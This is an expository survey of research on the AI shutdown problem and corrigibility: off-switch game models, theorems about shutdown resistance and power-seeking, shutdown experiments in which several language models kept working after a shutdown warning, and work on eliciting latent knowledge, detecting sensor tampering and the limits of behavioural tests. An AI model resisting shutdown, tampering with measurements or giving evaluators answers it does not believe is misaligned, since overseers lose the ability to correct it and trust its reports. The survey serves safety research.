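Soares and his colleagues also gave a narrower version about a shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases it as five requirements. The system must shut down when someone presses the button. It must not prevent people from pressing the button, and it must not press the button itself or cause anyone else to. It must build only successors that also shut down on command, and it must otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Without the last requirement, a machine that never did anything would meet the definition.

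### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies corrigible behaviour in an assistant that is unsure what the human wants. The assistant is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the assistant off. Its only goal is to maximise the value to her.

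A rational human approves exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting earns the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U, which acting would earn, and never less than 0, which switching off would earn. On average, therefore,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and waiting is never worse than the best alternative. It is strictly better if the assistant thinks U might be positive and might be negative.

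Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant can book Alice an expensive hotel, and it considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely for U, the hotel's worth to her. Booking without asking has an average value of 10. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an average value of 18.

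The assistant cannot distinguish the environment where Alice likes the hotel from the one where she does not until it asks. Asking is like opening the case of the two-button machine, except that it carries no penalty and cannot damage anything. The off-switch game therefore lets the assistant tell the two environments apart, as long as asking carries no penalty and the answer is correct.

Alice's correctness matters because the assistant gains from asking her only if being switched off is evidence that the booking was a bad idea. If she approved at random with probability p, regardless of the hotel's value, asking would have an expected value of p·E[U], which is never more than the better of booking (E[U]) and doing nothing (0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives no information about whether the action was a good idea.

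### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose the assistant is more confident and considers values between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking without asking now earns 40 on average and asking earns 40.5, a gain of only half a point. Neth points out that the assistant may misread Alice's answer, for instance over a noisy line, and a small error rate would cancel this gain.

Let e be the probability that the answer is wrong, either because the assistant mishears it or because Alice misjudges the hotel. If every answer were correct, the average payoff would be 40.5. If every answer were wrong, Alice would get the hotel only when she disliked it, for an average of 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The average payoff from asking is therefore 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e = 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. For the less confident assistant in the first example, the average payoff from asking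 is 18 − 26e, and asking remains worthwhile up to an error rate of about 31 per cent.

The more an assistant learns about someone, the less reason it has to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an assistant that overrates its own knowledge will also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

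Neth also objects that an AI system might not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers expected utility. Good assumed a decision-maker that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. A decision-maker that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to know. For example, suppose a "no" could reach an assistant as a "yes", so that the worst outcome of asking is −10, while doing nothing yields 0. An assistant that looked only at the worst case would switch itself off without asking.

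Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system can only approximate it. Neth notes that if a system has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which refusing free information maximizes expected utility. This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise or how much is at stake in them.

### When the reward function contains an error

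The assistant may also assign zero probability to the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies this case in a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. A number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human knows which it is. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. She tells the assistant which action to take, and the assistant decides whether to obey.

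In one case out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty assistant then values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are better than 1. Because it allows for occasional human mistakes, it treats any order to do something else as a mistake. In 5 per cent of games, the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These games reduce her expected payoff by 2.5, and the other 95 per cent add at most 1.9, so she expects to lose however she plays. Adding a shutdown command does not change this if the assistant still decides whether to obey it.

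Carey then hard-codes the assistant to obey any shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one. The human gets 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. This protection disappears if the assistant can avoid the states in which the shutdown button works.

Two obvious fixes also fail. If the programmers give the assistant a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong. If they give it exactly the reward it expected from continuing, a method called *utility indifference*, small incentives determine its behaviour. It lets the human use the button if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if doing so brings a slight gain, such as some spare parts.

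An order to shut down can only help the assistant distinguish between environments it considers possible, and the faulty assistant considers none in which stopping is best. Training could produce a similar error, such as by swapping the rewards of two states that the agent never visited. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small module that engineers can verify, because people will need it most when the rest of the design has failed.

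### Two people's worth of missing information

Alice knew everything relevant about the hotel, but people often know less than their software about the action it is about to take. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that even when the assistant has the right goal and the human is rational, the assistant should sometimes act without asking.

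In the File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a program that works on one version, either legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

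| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The human sees the row and the assistant sees the column. Someone who saw both would run the program only where the payoff is positive and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average.

The assistant cannot tell apart the two states in a column, and the human cannot tell apart the two in a row. Each of these four pairs has one positive and one negative payoff, so the correct decisions for its two states are opposite.

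If the assistant always waits, the human must decide from the row alone. On version 1.0, running the program is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The human and the assistant together earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The legacy column then contributes 3 − 1, and the modern column contributes 5 because she approves modern code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other joint policy is as good. The following table gives the average payoff for each of the assistant's nine policies when the human replies as well as possible.

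| | Run modern code | Ask about modern code | Stop if code is modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run legacy code** | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| **Ask about legacy code** | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Stop if code is legacy** | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

Always waiting does badly because the human makes the wrong decision about legacy code on both versions. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have earned 3, and approves it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Running legacy code without asking avoids the first mistake but not the second, which loses 1 in a quarter of games and accounts for the whole difference between 7/4 and 2.

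A rule that the assistant must always ask would reduce this user's payoff by 3/4 of a unit per game. She and the assistant share the same payoff, so it is not working against her when it acts alone. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for caution, because the payoffs in such a model may leave out something she cares about. If they do, she loses her chance to object whenever the assistant acts alone. They also assume that the game has only one round, that asking does not reduce the payoff, and that both sides know the rules.

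### Why more information can mean less asking

The difficulty disappears if the assistant can tell the human, in one bit, whether the code is legacy or modern. It can then always wait, and they earn the full 2. They also earn 2 if she instead tells the assistant her version and it decides alone.

Garber and colleagues generalize this using *redundant observations*. The assistant's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state beyond what the human's observations provide. In that case, the assistant always waits in at least one best joint policy, because the human can make any decision at least as well as it can, even if she doesn't know everything. If instead the human's observations are redundant given the assistant's, the assistant never waits in at least one best joint policy. The assistant could always defer in the original off-switch game because its observations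 there were redundant.

Moving gradually towards the first case, by telling the human more or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant ask more often. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample for each change. The first has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
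| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the digit before the point, she cannot tell 1.0 from 1.1. She refuses on both and approves on 2.0. The assistant's best policy is to ask about both types, and they earn (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full version number, she can approve type B on 1.1 and gain 3, but approving type A there would lose 2. The best joint policy is then for her to refuse only on 1.0, while the assistant asks about type B and runs type A without asking. With the extra information, the assistant asks less often and their payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If it still always asked, they would earn 7/6.

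The second counterexample involves an assistant that repairs software for either a novice or an expert. When there are few, some or many bugs, the repair is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. If the assistant can see how many bugs there are, it asks unless there are many. If it can only distinguish "few" from "more than few", it asks only when there are few, so taking information away from the assistant makes it ask less.

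A limited message can have the same effect. In a third game, the assistant sees one of three things, two of them rare. Without messages, it always asks. If it can send a message with two possible values, it can tell the human which rare case has arisen, ask her about those cases, and act alone in the common case. With three possible values, it can go back to always asking. Under the payoffs that Garber and colleagues print for the two-value version, always asking does equally well, but raising one payoff slightly removes the tie.

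All three examples have the same explanation. New information lets the human and the assistant run the program in a set of states they could not pick out before, and the best such set may require the assistant to ask more or less often. If both play as well as possible, extra information never lowers their payoff. But a human who ignores what a request implies about the assistant's observations can do worse with more information, and an assistant could then gain by keeping her less informed. Garber and colleagues do not settle how often such games resemble real situations.

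### Putting deference first

A designer who wants the assistant to ask anyway can reward asking directly. Nayebi argues for this with an impossibility result and a construction that avoids it.

Nayebi's impossibility result (Proposition 1) concerns an agent that maximizes a single stream of rewards with discount factor γ. According to the proposition, no single reward function satisfies all five shutdown criteria across environments with three features. Shutting down earns the agent 0 forever. A tampering action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward. Some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward.

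The proof compares the total discounted reward from each option. Suppose the highest genuine reward is 1 per step, the constant reward from tampering is 2.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent then earns at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from honest work, 25 from tampering and 0 from shutting down. It therefore tampers if it can, and it resists shutdown whenever it expects to earn anything by continuing. Nayebi also describes an environment with a resource that gives half the constant reward, 1.25 per step, and can be reached only through a catastrophic state. An agent that cannot tamper goes through the catastrophe to reach the resource if the resource is close enough.

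This proof does not use a pair of indistinguishable environments, and better observations would not help the agent behave well. The tampering step assumes that the agent values whatever reward it will receive after tampering. An agent that judged the future by its original reward function would gain nothing by tampering.

Nayebi's construction gives the agent five objectives, each with a smaller weight than the one before.

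| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in how well other goals could be achieved |
| Usefulness | The value of the task, between −B and B |

The weights must differ enough that the lower objectives can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose B is 1, the smallest penalty for lack of caution is ½, and the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and fails completely at the task. An agent that does not wait scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting therefore always scores higher, so the agent waits. Similar comparisons show that it also tells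 the truth and avoids side effects.

In the File Deletion Game, such an agent would always ask. Without messages, its payoff would be 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the agent make statements, and it chooses the most useful one that its higher objectives permit. If "this is legacy code" is permitted, the agent will say so and the human can get the full payoff of 2, so deferring loses nothing. Deferring greatly reduces the payoff when the agent cannot explain what it knows in time, or when the human cannot understand the explanation.

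The agent defers because waiting earns it the largest reward, whatever the human then decides, and because the one-step game contains no tampering action. Having five objectives does not by itself avoid the impossibility result, since their weighted total is still a single number.

Deference alone does not guarantee a good outcome either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so an agent that properly asks for approval still produces −2. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

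The proof also covers objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. With the weights above, if the error in the learned total is at most 0.01 and the policy is within 0.01 of the best, the probability that the agent acts without permission, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most 16 per cent. But the error must be that small in every possible history, including those that never occurred in training. For agents that act over many steps, the proof needs margins larger than anything the agent could gain later. No choice of weights achieves this if γ is ½ or more, as it usually is in reinforcement learning. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards in that case.

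### Preferences and requests

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a pessimistic conclusion without assuming any missing information. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions. In the first, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after a press.

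Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. Leaving the button alone gives a 50 per cent chance of a press and an average of 5. Interfering lowers the chance to 10 per cent and raises the average to 9.

The conditions are mostly standard axioms about preferences. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, and swapping one prospect for an equally good one must make no difference to it. It must also plan by predicting its own later choices and must not care about interfering with the button for its own sake. The result holds even if the agent knows exactly which environment it is in, so extra observations about the button would not change it. A designer has to give up one of the conditions or prevent the preference from arising, for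 example by training agents to be neutral between longer and shorter runs, which reduces performance.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but argues that it omits an important fact, that people normally ask a system to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful. Suppose an agent believes that continuing has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster worth −500 and is otherwise worth 10. Continuing is then worth 4.9 on average. If people request a shutdown 90 per cent of the time when a disaster is coming and 1 per cent of the time when it is not, a request raises the chance of disaster to about 48 per cent. Continuing is now worth about −233, and an agent that satisfies all of Thornley's conditions will want the button pressed.

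Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to interfering with a button after someone has asked it to stop, so it may violate Thornley's last condition. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

The safe and disastrous environments look the same to the agent until the request. The request helps the agent tell them apart, much as Alice's answer does in the off-switch game. Like her answer, it helps only if the agent counts the disaster as bad and thinks people can recognize one coming. Carey's faulty assistant would ignore the request. Thorstad replies that the theorem does not show that AI systems will be so indifferent to human wishes, so anyone who expects this has to argue for it separately. That is correct, but settling the question then requires evidence about how trained systems behave.

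### Shutdown experiments with language models

The most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses is a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

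When the prompt also included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the instruction was to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on three models in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared completely when the prompt gave shutdown priority and included an explanation that the models could comply by continuing to use the command. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

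These results fit an explanation based on indistinguishable environments. The original prompt could have come from a user who wants the problems solved and regards the shutdown as an obstacle, or from one who wants the model to stop when told. A sentence stating what takes priority distinguishes the two, just as restating the hidden event restored Heng's model to a perfect score. If this explanation is right, the resistance came from an unclear request, and a developer can remove it by writing a clearer one.

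Another explanation fits the same results. A model may work out that shutting down would prevent it from finishing the task and treat that as a reason to resist, but give explicit instructions more weight, so it would also comply with a clear prompt. The two explanations predict different behavior when no instruction covers the situation, or when a model has been trained much harder to finish long tasks. These experiments did not test either case.

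Thorstad also warns against drawing large conclusions from one maths task in which continuing harmed nobody, especially since most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. All the models named here date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems in use now.

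## Goals and reports that training data cannot tell apart

Training adjusts a model until it does well on a set of examples, and several different rules can do equally well on the same set. One model may stop when asked because it gives weight to the request, and another because stopping happened to be rewarded. Their training records may be identical, and their behavior differs only in situations that the examples left out. For a developer deciding whether to trust the model, these two possibilities are paired environments.

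In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. The coin was at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same rewards. The agent learned the second goal. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

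In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. Let U be the intended reward function, and let W be another that has the same best policies as U in every training situation but very different ones in some new situation. Suppose that training may produce any agent that performs optimally on the training data. One such agent is optimal for W everywhere. Training may produce it because its policies are also optimal for U in every training situation, but in the new situation it performs very badly under U.

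The proof depends on the word "may". Under the paper's definition, training may produce either of two agents if it could do so "for all the developers know". The lemma therefore describes what developers cannot rule out, without giving its probability.

One extra level with the coin in the middle would distinguish the two CoinRun rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) turns this idea into a general method. It uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to help train several different rules that all fit the labelled data, then uses a few more labels to choose among them. Its tests included bird photographs in which waterbirds always appeared against water, so "waterbird" and "water" fitted the labels equally well.

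### Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the same idea to shutdown. Their agent has learned some reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. It then enters a new state from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One action shuts it down permanently, while others lead to states it can keep revisiting, such as a workshop where it can stay indefinitely.

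The agent never visited these states in training, so their rewards can change without affecting how well a goal fits the training data. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. Goal A gives the off state a reward of 1 and the workshop 0, and goal B swaps the two rewards.

| Goal | Reward of off state | Reward of workshop | Total from shutting down | Total from staying in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
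| A | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The off state gives a reward only once, but the workshop gives one at every step, for a total of 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99. An agent with goal A shuts down and an agent with goal B does not, although both goals fit the training data equally well.

The swap works for other rewards too. Let V be the agent's expected number of visits to the workshop, with later visits discounted. If shutting down is the best choice, the off state's reward a must be at least V times the workshop's reward b. So when V is greater than 1, a is greater than b unless both are zero. After the swap, staying is worth V·a and shutting down is worth only b, so the agent stays.

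V exceeds 1 if the agent is patient enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that needs three steps to reach the workshop has a V of only 0.5. If the off state is worth 1 and the workshop 0.8, this agent shuts down before the swap. It also shuts down after the swap, because the off state is then worth 0.8 and the workshop only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

There are more swaps when the agent can revisit more states. If there are nine workshops and the off state, with a reward of 1 in one of the ten places and 0 in the others, only one of the ten possible goals favours shutdown. In general, if the agent can revisit n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that oppose it. These versions are all different because each swap moves the high reward to a different state, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in such a family oppose shutdown.

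Krakovna and Kramar take this counting step from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which shows that the step applies to many kinds of decision-making besides perfect optimization.

The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative. If every state, including the off state, gives a reward of −0.1 per visit, the agent's total reward is about −0.1 if it shuts down and −9.9 if it stays in the workshop. Swapping the rewards of two states changes nothing because they are equal, so the agent shuts down both before and after the swap.

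### Are all the goals that fit equally likely?

A count of goals does not by itself show how likely training is to produce them, because training could consistently produce one of the rare goals that favour shutdown. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data. They acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption.

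Even if every goal is equally likely, the chance of a goal that favours shutdown also depends on how one lists the goals. If exactly one of the ten places has a reward, the chance is 10 per cent. If each place can independently have a reward of 0 or 1, only one of the 1,024 possible goals favours shutdown, so the chance is below 0.1 per cent. With just two goals listed, "comply with requests to stop" and "resist them", the chance is 50 per cent.

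Thorstad rejects the premise because it ignores what a model learns from similar situations. He imagines somebody who finds an unattended albino snake. She could steal the snake, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. She walks away, because she has learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. If every goal consistent with her past were equally likely, the chance of her walking away would be at most one half, and would fall with each further option. Trained models also represent features that many situations share, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. For the same reason, a model that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour new ones.

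The CoinRun result supports Thorstad on this point. If training had left the agent's behavior in the new levels completely open, it would have been no more likely to go to the end than anywhere else. Instead it carried over something it had learned, though not what was intended. Learning from shared features makes most of the strange goals in the count very unlikely, but it leaves a few that a network picks up easily, and the network may end up with one of these instead of the intended goal.

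Language models show the same mixture. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, only on slanted political articles, with a label in each prompt giving the slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When they then used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training, the model treated opposite sides even-handedly in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels and 49.4 per cent for one trained with shuffled labels. Under the equal-chances premise, a new label would have given the model no information, but this model evidently used the meaning of the word.

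The slanted articles still had an effect, since the original model had scored 82.0 per cent. The grader was a language model closely related to the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

The swapped-reward theorem therefore proves that a good training record cannot exclude a goal that opposes shutdown, but it gives little reason to expect one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues similarly that the more a theorem about power-seeking assumes about an agent's goals or surroundings, the less it supports the claim that power is useful for most goals. Developers can still improve the training data on shutdown. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and situations with catastrophic risks, and that adding plenty of both could make models safer.

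### Two reporters

In CoinRun, a developer can tell the possible goals apart with one more level, because she can see where the coin is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which she cannot supply a distinguishing example.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some produce a good picture by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. The developers want to use the predictor to find out whether the diamond is really there.

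They therefore train a *reporter*, an extra part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the right answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every question in this data correctly. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has worked out. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. If a thief openly carries the diamond away, both answer that it is gone. If a thief takes it and leaves a convincing image of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

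People cannot label the second kind of case correctly, because by definition it fools them. Labelling it anyway would make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people were fooled in ten of 1,000 training answers, for example, the direct translator's answers would differ from ten of the labels, while the human simulator's would match them all.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if the agent considers it the most probable. A football referee who relays a wrong call from a normally reliable linesman is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer, the honest answer is also the truthful one. An evaluator who always knew the truth could therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

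Real evaluators make mistakes. Every agent that is optimal for the feedback repeats the training mistakes it can predict, even though it believes something else. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because telling the truth may still earn the best expected feedback. Suppose instead that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. "Match the truth" and "match the evaluator" then have the same best policies in training but different ones outside it, so by the lemma that covers CoinRun, training may produce the human simulator.

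The paper's abstract concludes that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem also assumes that developers cannot tell which agent training will produce among those that fit the feedback. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours some rules over others even when the feedback scores them equally. If a developer could show that it favours direct translators, the theorem would not apply, but she would need evidence other than the training score.

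Some evidence suggests that models can be more accurate than the labels they are trained on. Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a strong model, trained on a weaker model's answers, avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Their second experiment closely resembles the case of the two reporters. The model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing it out and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5.

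If s is spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it. When the user is right, checking the sum and always agreeing lead to the same verdict. The basic reward is therefore the same on average whether a model checks the sum or always agrees. The model wrongly agreed 47.4 per cent of the time before training and 47.9 per cent afterwards.

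The researchers then added a label to each prompt that revealed how suggestible the evaluator was. Checking the sum now clearly earned more reward whenever s was below 1. In the test, the label described an evaluator stricter than any in training. Wrong agreement fell to 21.6 per cent on average. The model learned to use the label in six of nine training runs, but went on agreeing with the user in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance partly determined which rule the model learned.

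Other proposals aim to favour the direct translator without better labels. One could reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator's answers depend on everything the predictor has computed and can vary even when the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary a great deal but are no more accurate. If the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomised version is too, so penalties for complexity or computing time do not remove it.

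### Can the mechanism reveal a tampered sensor?

The two reporters give the same answers in training but compute them differently. Paul Christiano has since asked whether a program could use such a difference to detect tampering directly. Normally, the predictor predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. When somebody fakes the picture, the predictor reaches the same forecast in a different way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for forecasts or answers produced by unusual internal computation, without trying to explain everything the model does.

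An efficient detector may not always exist, and Christiano illustrates this worry with prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ − a is divisible by n for every whole number a. Most composite numbers quickly fail this test. For example, 15 fails at a = 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15. But the composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a, because 560 happens to be divisible by 3 − 1, 11 − 1 and 17 − 1. A prime and 561 thus get the same result for different reasons, as a real diamond and a faked picture do.

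Suppose a program can use only this test to check whether a number is prime, and somebody asks it for a multiple of 3, larger than 3, that passes for every a. No such multiple is prime, so a successful search must return a composite number that passes, such as 561. The program finds this number even though it cannot tell it from a prime. Similarly, a system could tamper even if it could not tell tampering from success.

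A better test exists. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared. Modulo 561, 2¹⁴⁰ is 67, and 67² is 1, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew the simpler test for centuries before they found fast, reliable replacements in the 1970s. Training might likewise find a good predictor of camera pictures without finding a way to recognize the faked ones. If no efficient way exists, the direct translator is too hard to learn. Complete access to the network does not help, because all the information is already present and the difficulty is computational.

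In that case, Christiano writes, developers could protect the sensors so well that faking a good result is harder than achieving one. Christiano and colleagues had already explained that they would not want to rely on this, because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans and leaves powerful systems searching for ways to fool people.

A more modest aim is to protect the sensors just well enough that nobody fakes them by accident. Any system that proposes a successful fake must then be aiming for one, and that aim might be detectable even if the predictor's reasoning is not. But a proposer, like the search for multiples of 3, might succeed without distinguishing fakes from real outcomes. Finally, one could define what it means for a system to know that a sensor is faked, design detectors that work whenever it knows, and check separately that it does. The definition would have to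 apply to neural networks.

### How well detectors work so far

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to measure progress on detecting tampering. In one of them, short programs put a diamond in a vault, and further lines of code try to protect or steal it. Three checks measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description mentions a diamond. All three can pass without a diamond in the vault, for example when a thief leaves an equally hard rock and other lines overwrite the other two checks. A detector has to distinguish such cases from real successes, but its trusted examples come only from simple programs in which no tampering succeeds.

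One method learns from failed tampering. When the three checks disagree, something has probably interfered with them, so a detector can use these cases to learn what interference looks like inside the model. The method worked best on a set of stories about AI systems that must either earn a certain profit or deceive an auditor. Even there it was far from perfect, while a detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model's internal state contained information that the method failed to extract. A fourth dataset consists of programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, and failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in it. On that dataset, no method came much closer than simple baselines to matching a detector trained on the true answers.

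The more recent *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies a related task, detecting when a model uses a faulty shortcut. It trains models to answer correctly if a prompt names a character like Alice and to use the shortcut if the prompt names one like Bob. The detectors were given labelled examples only of easy questions with Alice-like names, and then had to find the shortcut on hard questions. Their score is the probability that the detector rates a random shortcut case as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It could also use unlabelled test examples, which makes the task easier. Llama's average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5.

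The detectors could also follow either of two rules that the data did not distinguish. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so flagging unfamiliar names worked as well as flagging faulty reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues introduced 32 different names, with new ones in the test, detection improved on only one task and often became much worse. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for dangerous situations.

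A model that gives a wrong answer often still contains the right one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on quirky models in which simple probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, recovered correct answers when the output was wrong. This suggests that the direct translator can be learned, at least for simple questions. But a probe trained on human labels can still pick up what people believe instead of what is true, because the labels are consistent with both.

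Capable models also report their beliefs more consistently than weak ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about an event from a large number of its responses, then asked the model for a single probability. For the best models, that number had over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, but it was a much poorer summary for weak models. Such consistency rules out a model that reports one belief and acts on another, but a human simulator could be just as consistent if it based all its answers and actions on what a person would believe.

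## Judging a model from its behaviour in tests

Detectors that read a model's internal activity are still unreliable, so developers rely mostly on a model's test answers to decide whether to release it. Here the decision-maker is the evaluator, and the paired environments are a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same answers on every test.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states a theorem about the limits of behavioural tests. A test covers a finite set of histories, each a record of prompts and replies. A model's policy may depend on both the history and any clue that it is in a test. Suppose two models have the same policy on every tested history, whatever the clue, but different policies on some other histories. Every possible set of test results then has the same probability for both models, so the evaluator cannot use the results to tell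 them apart, whatever method they use to judge them and however often they repeat the test.

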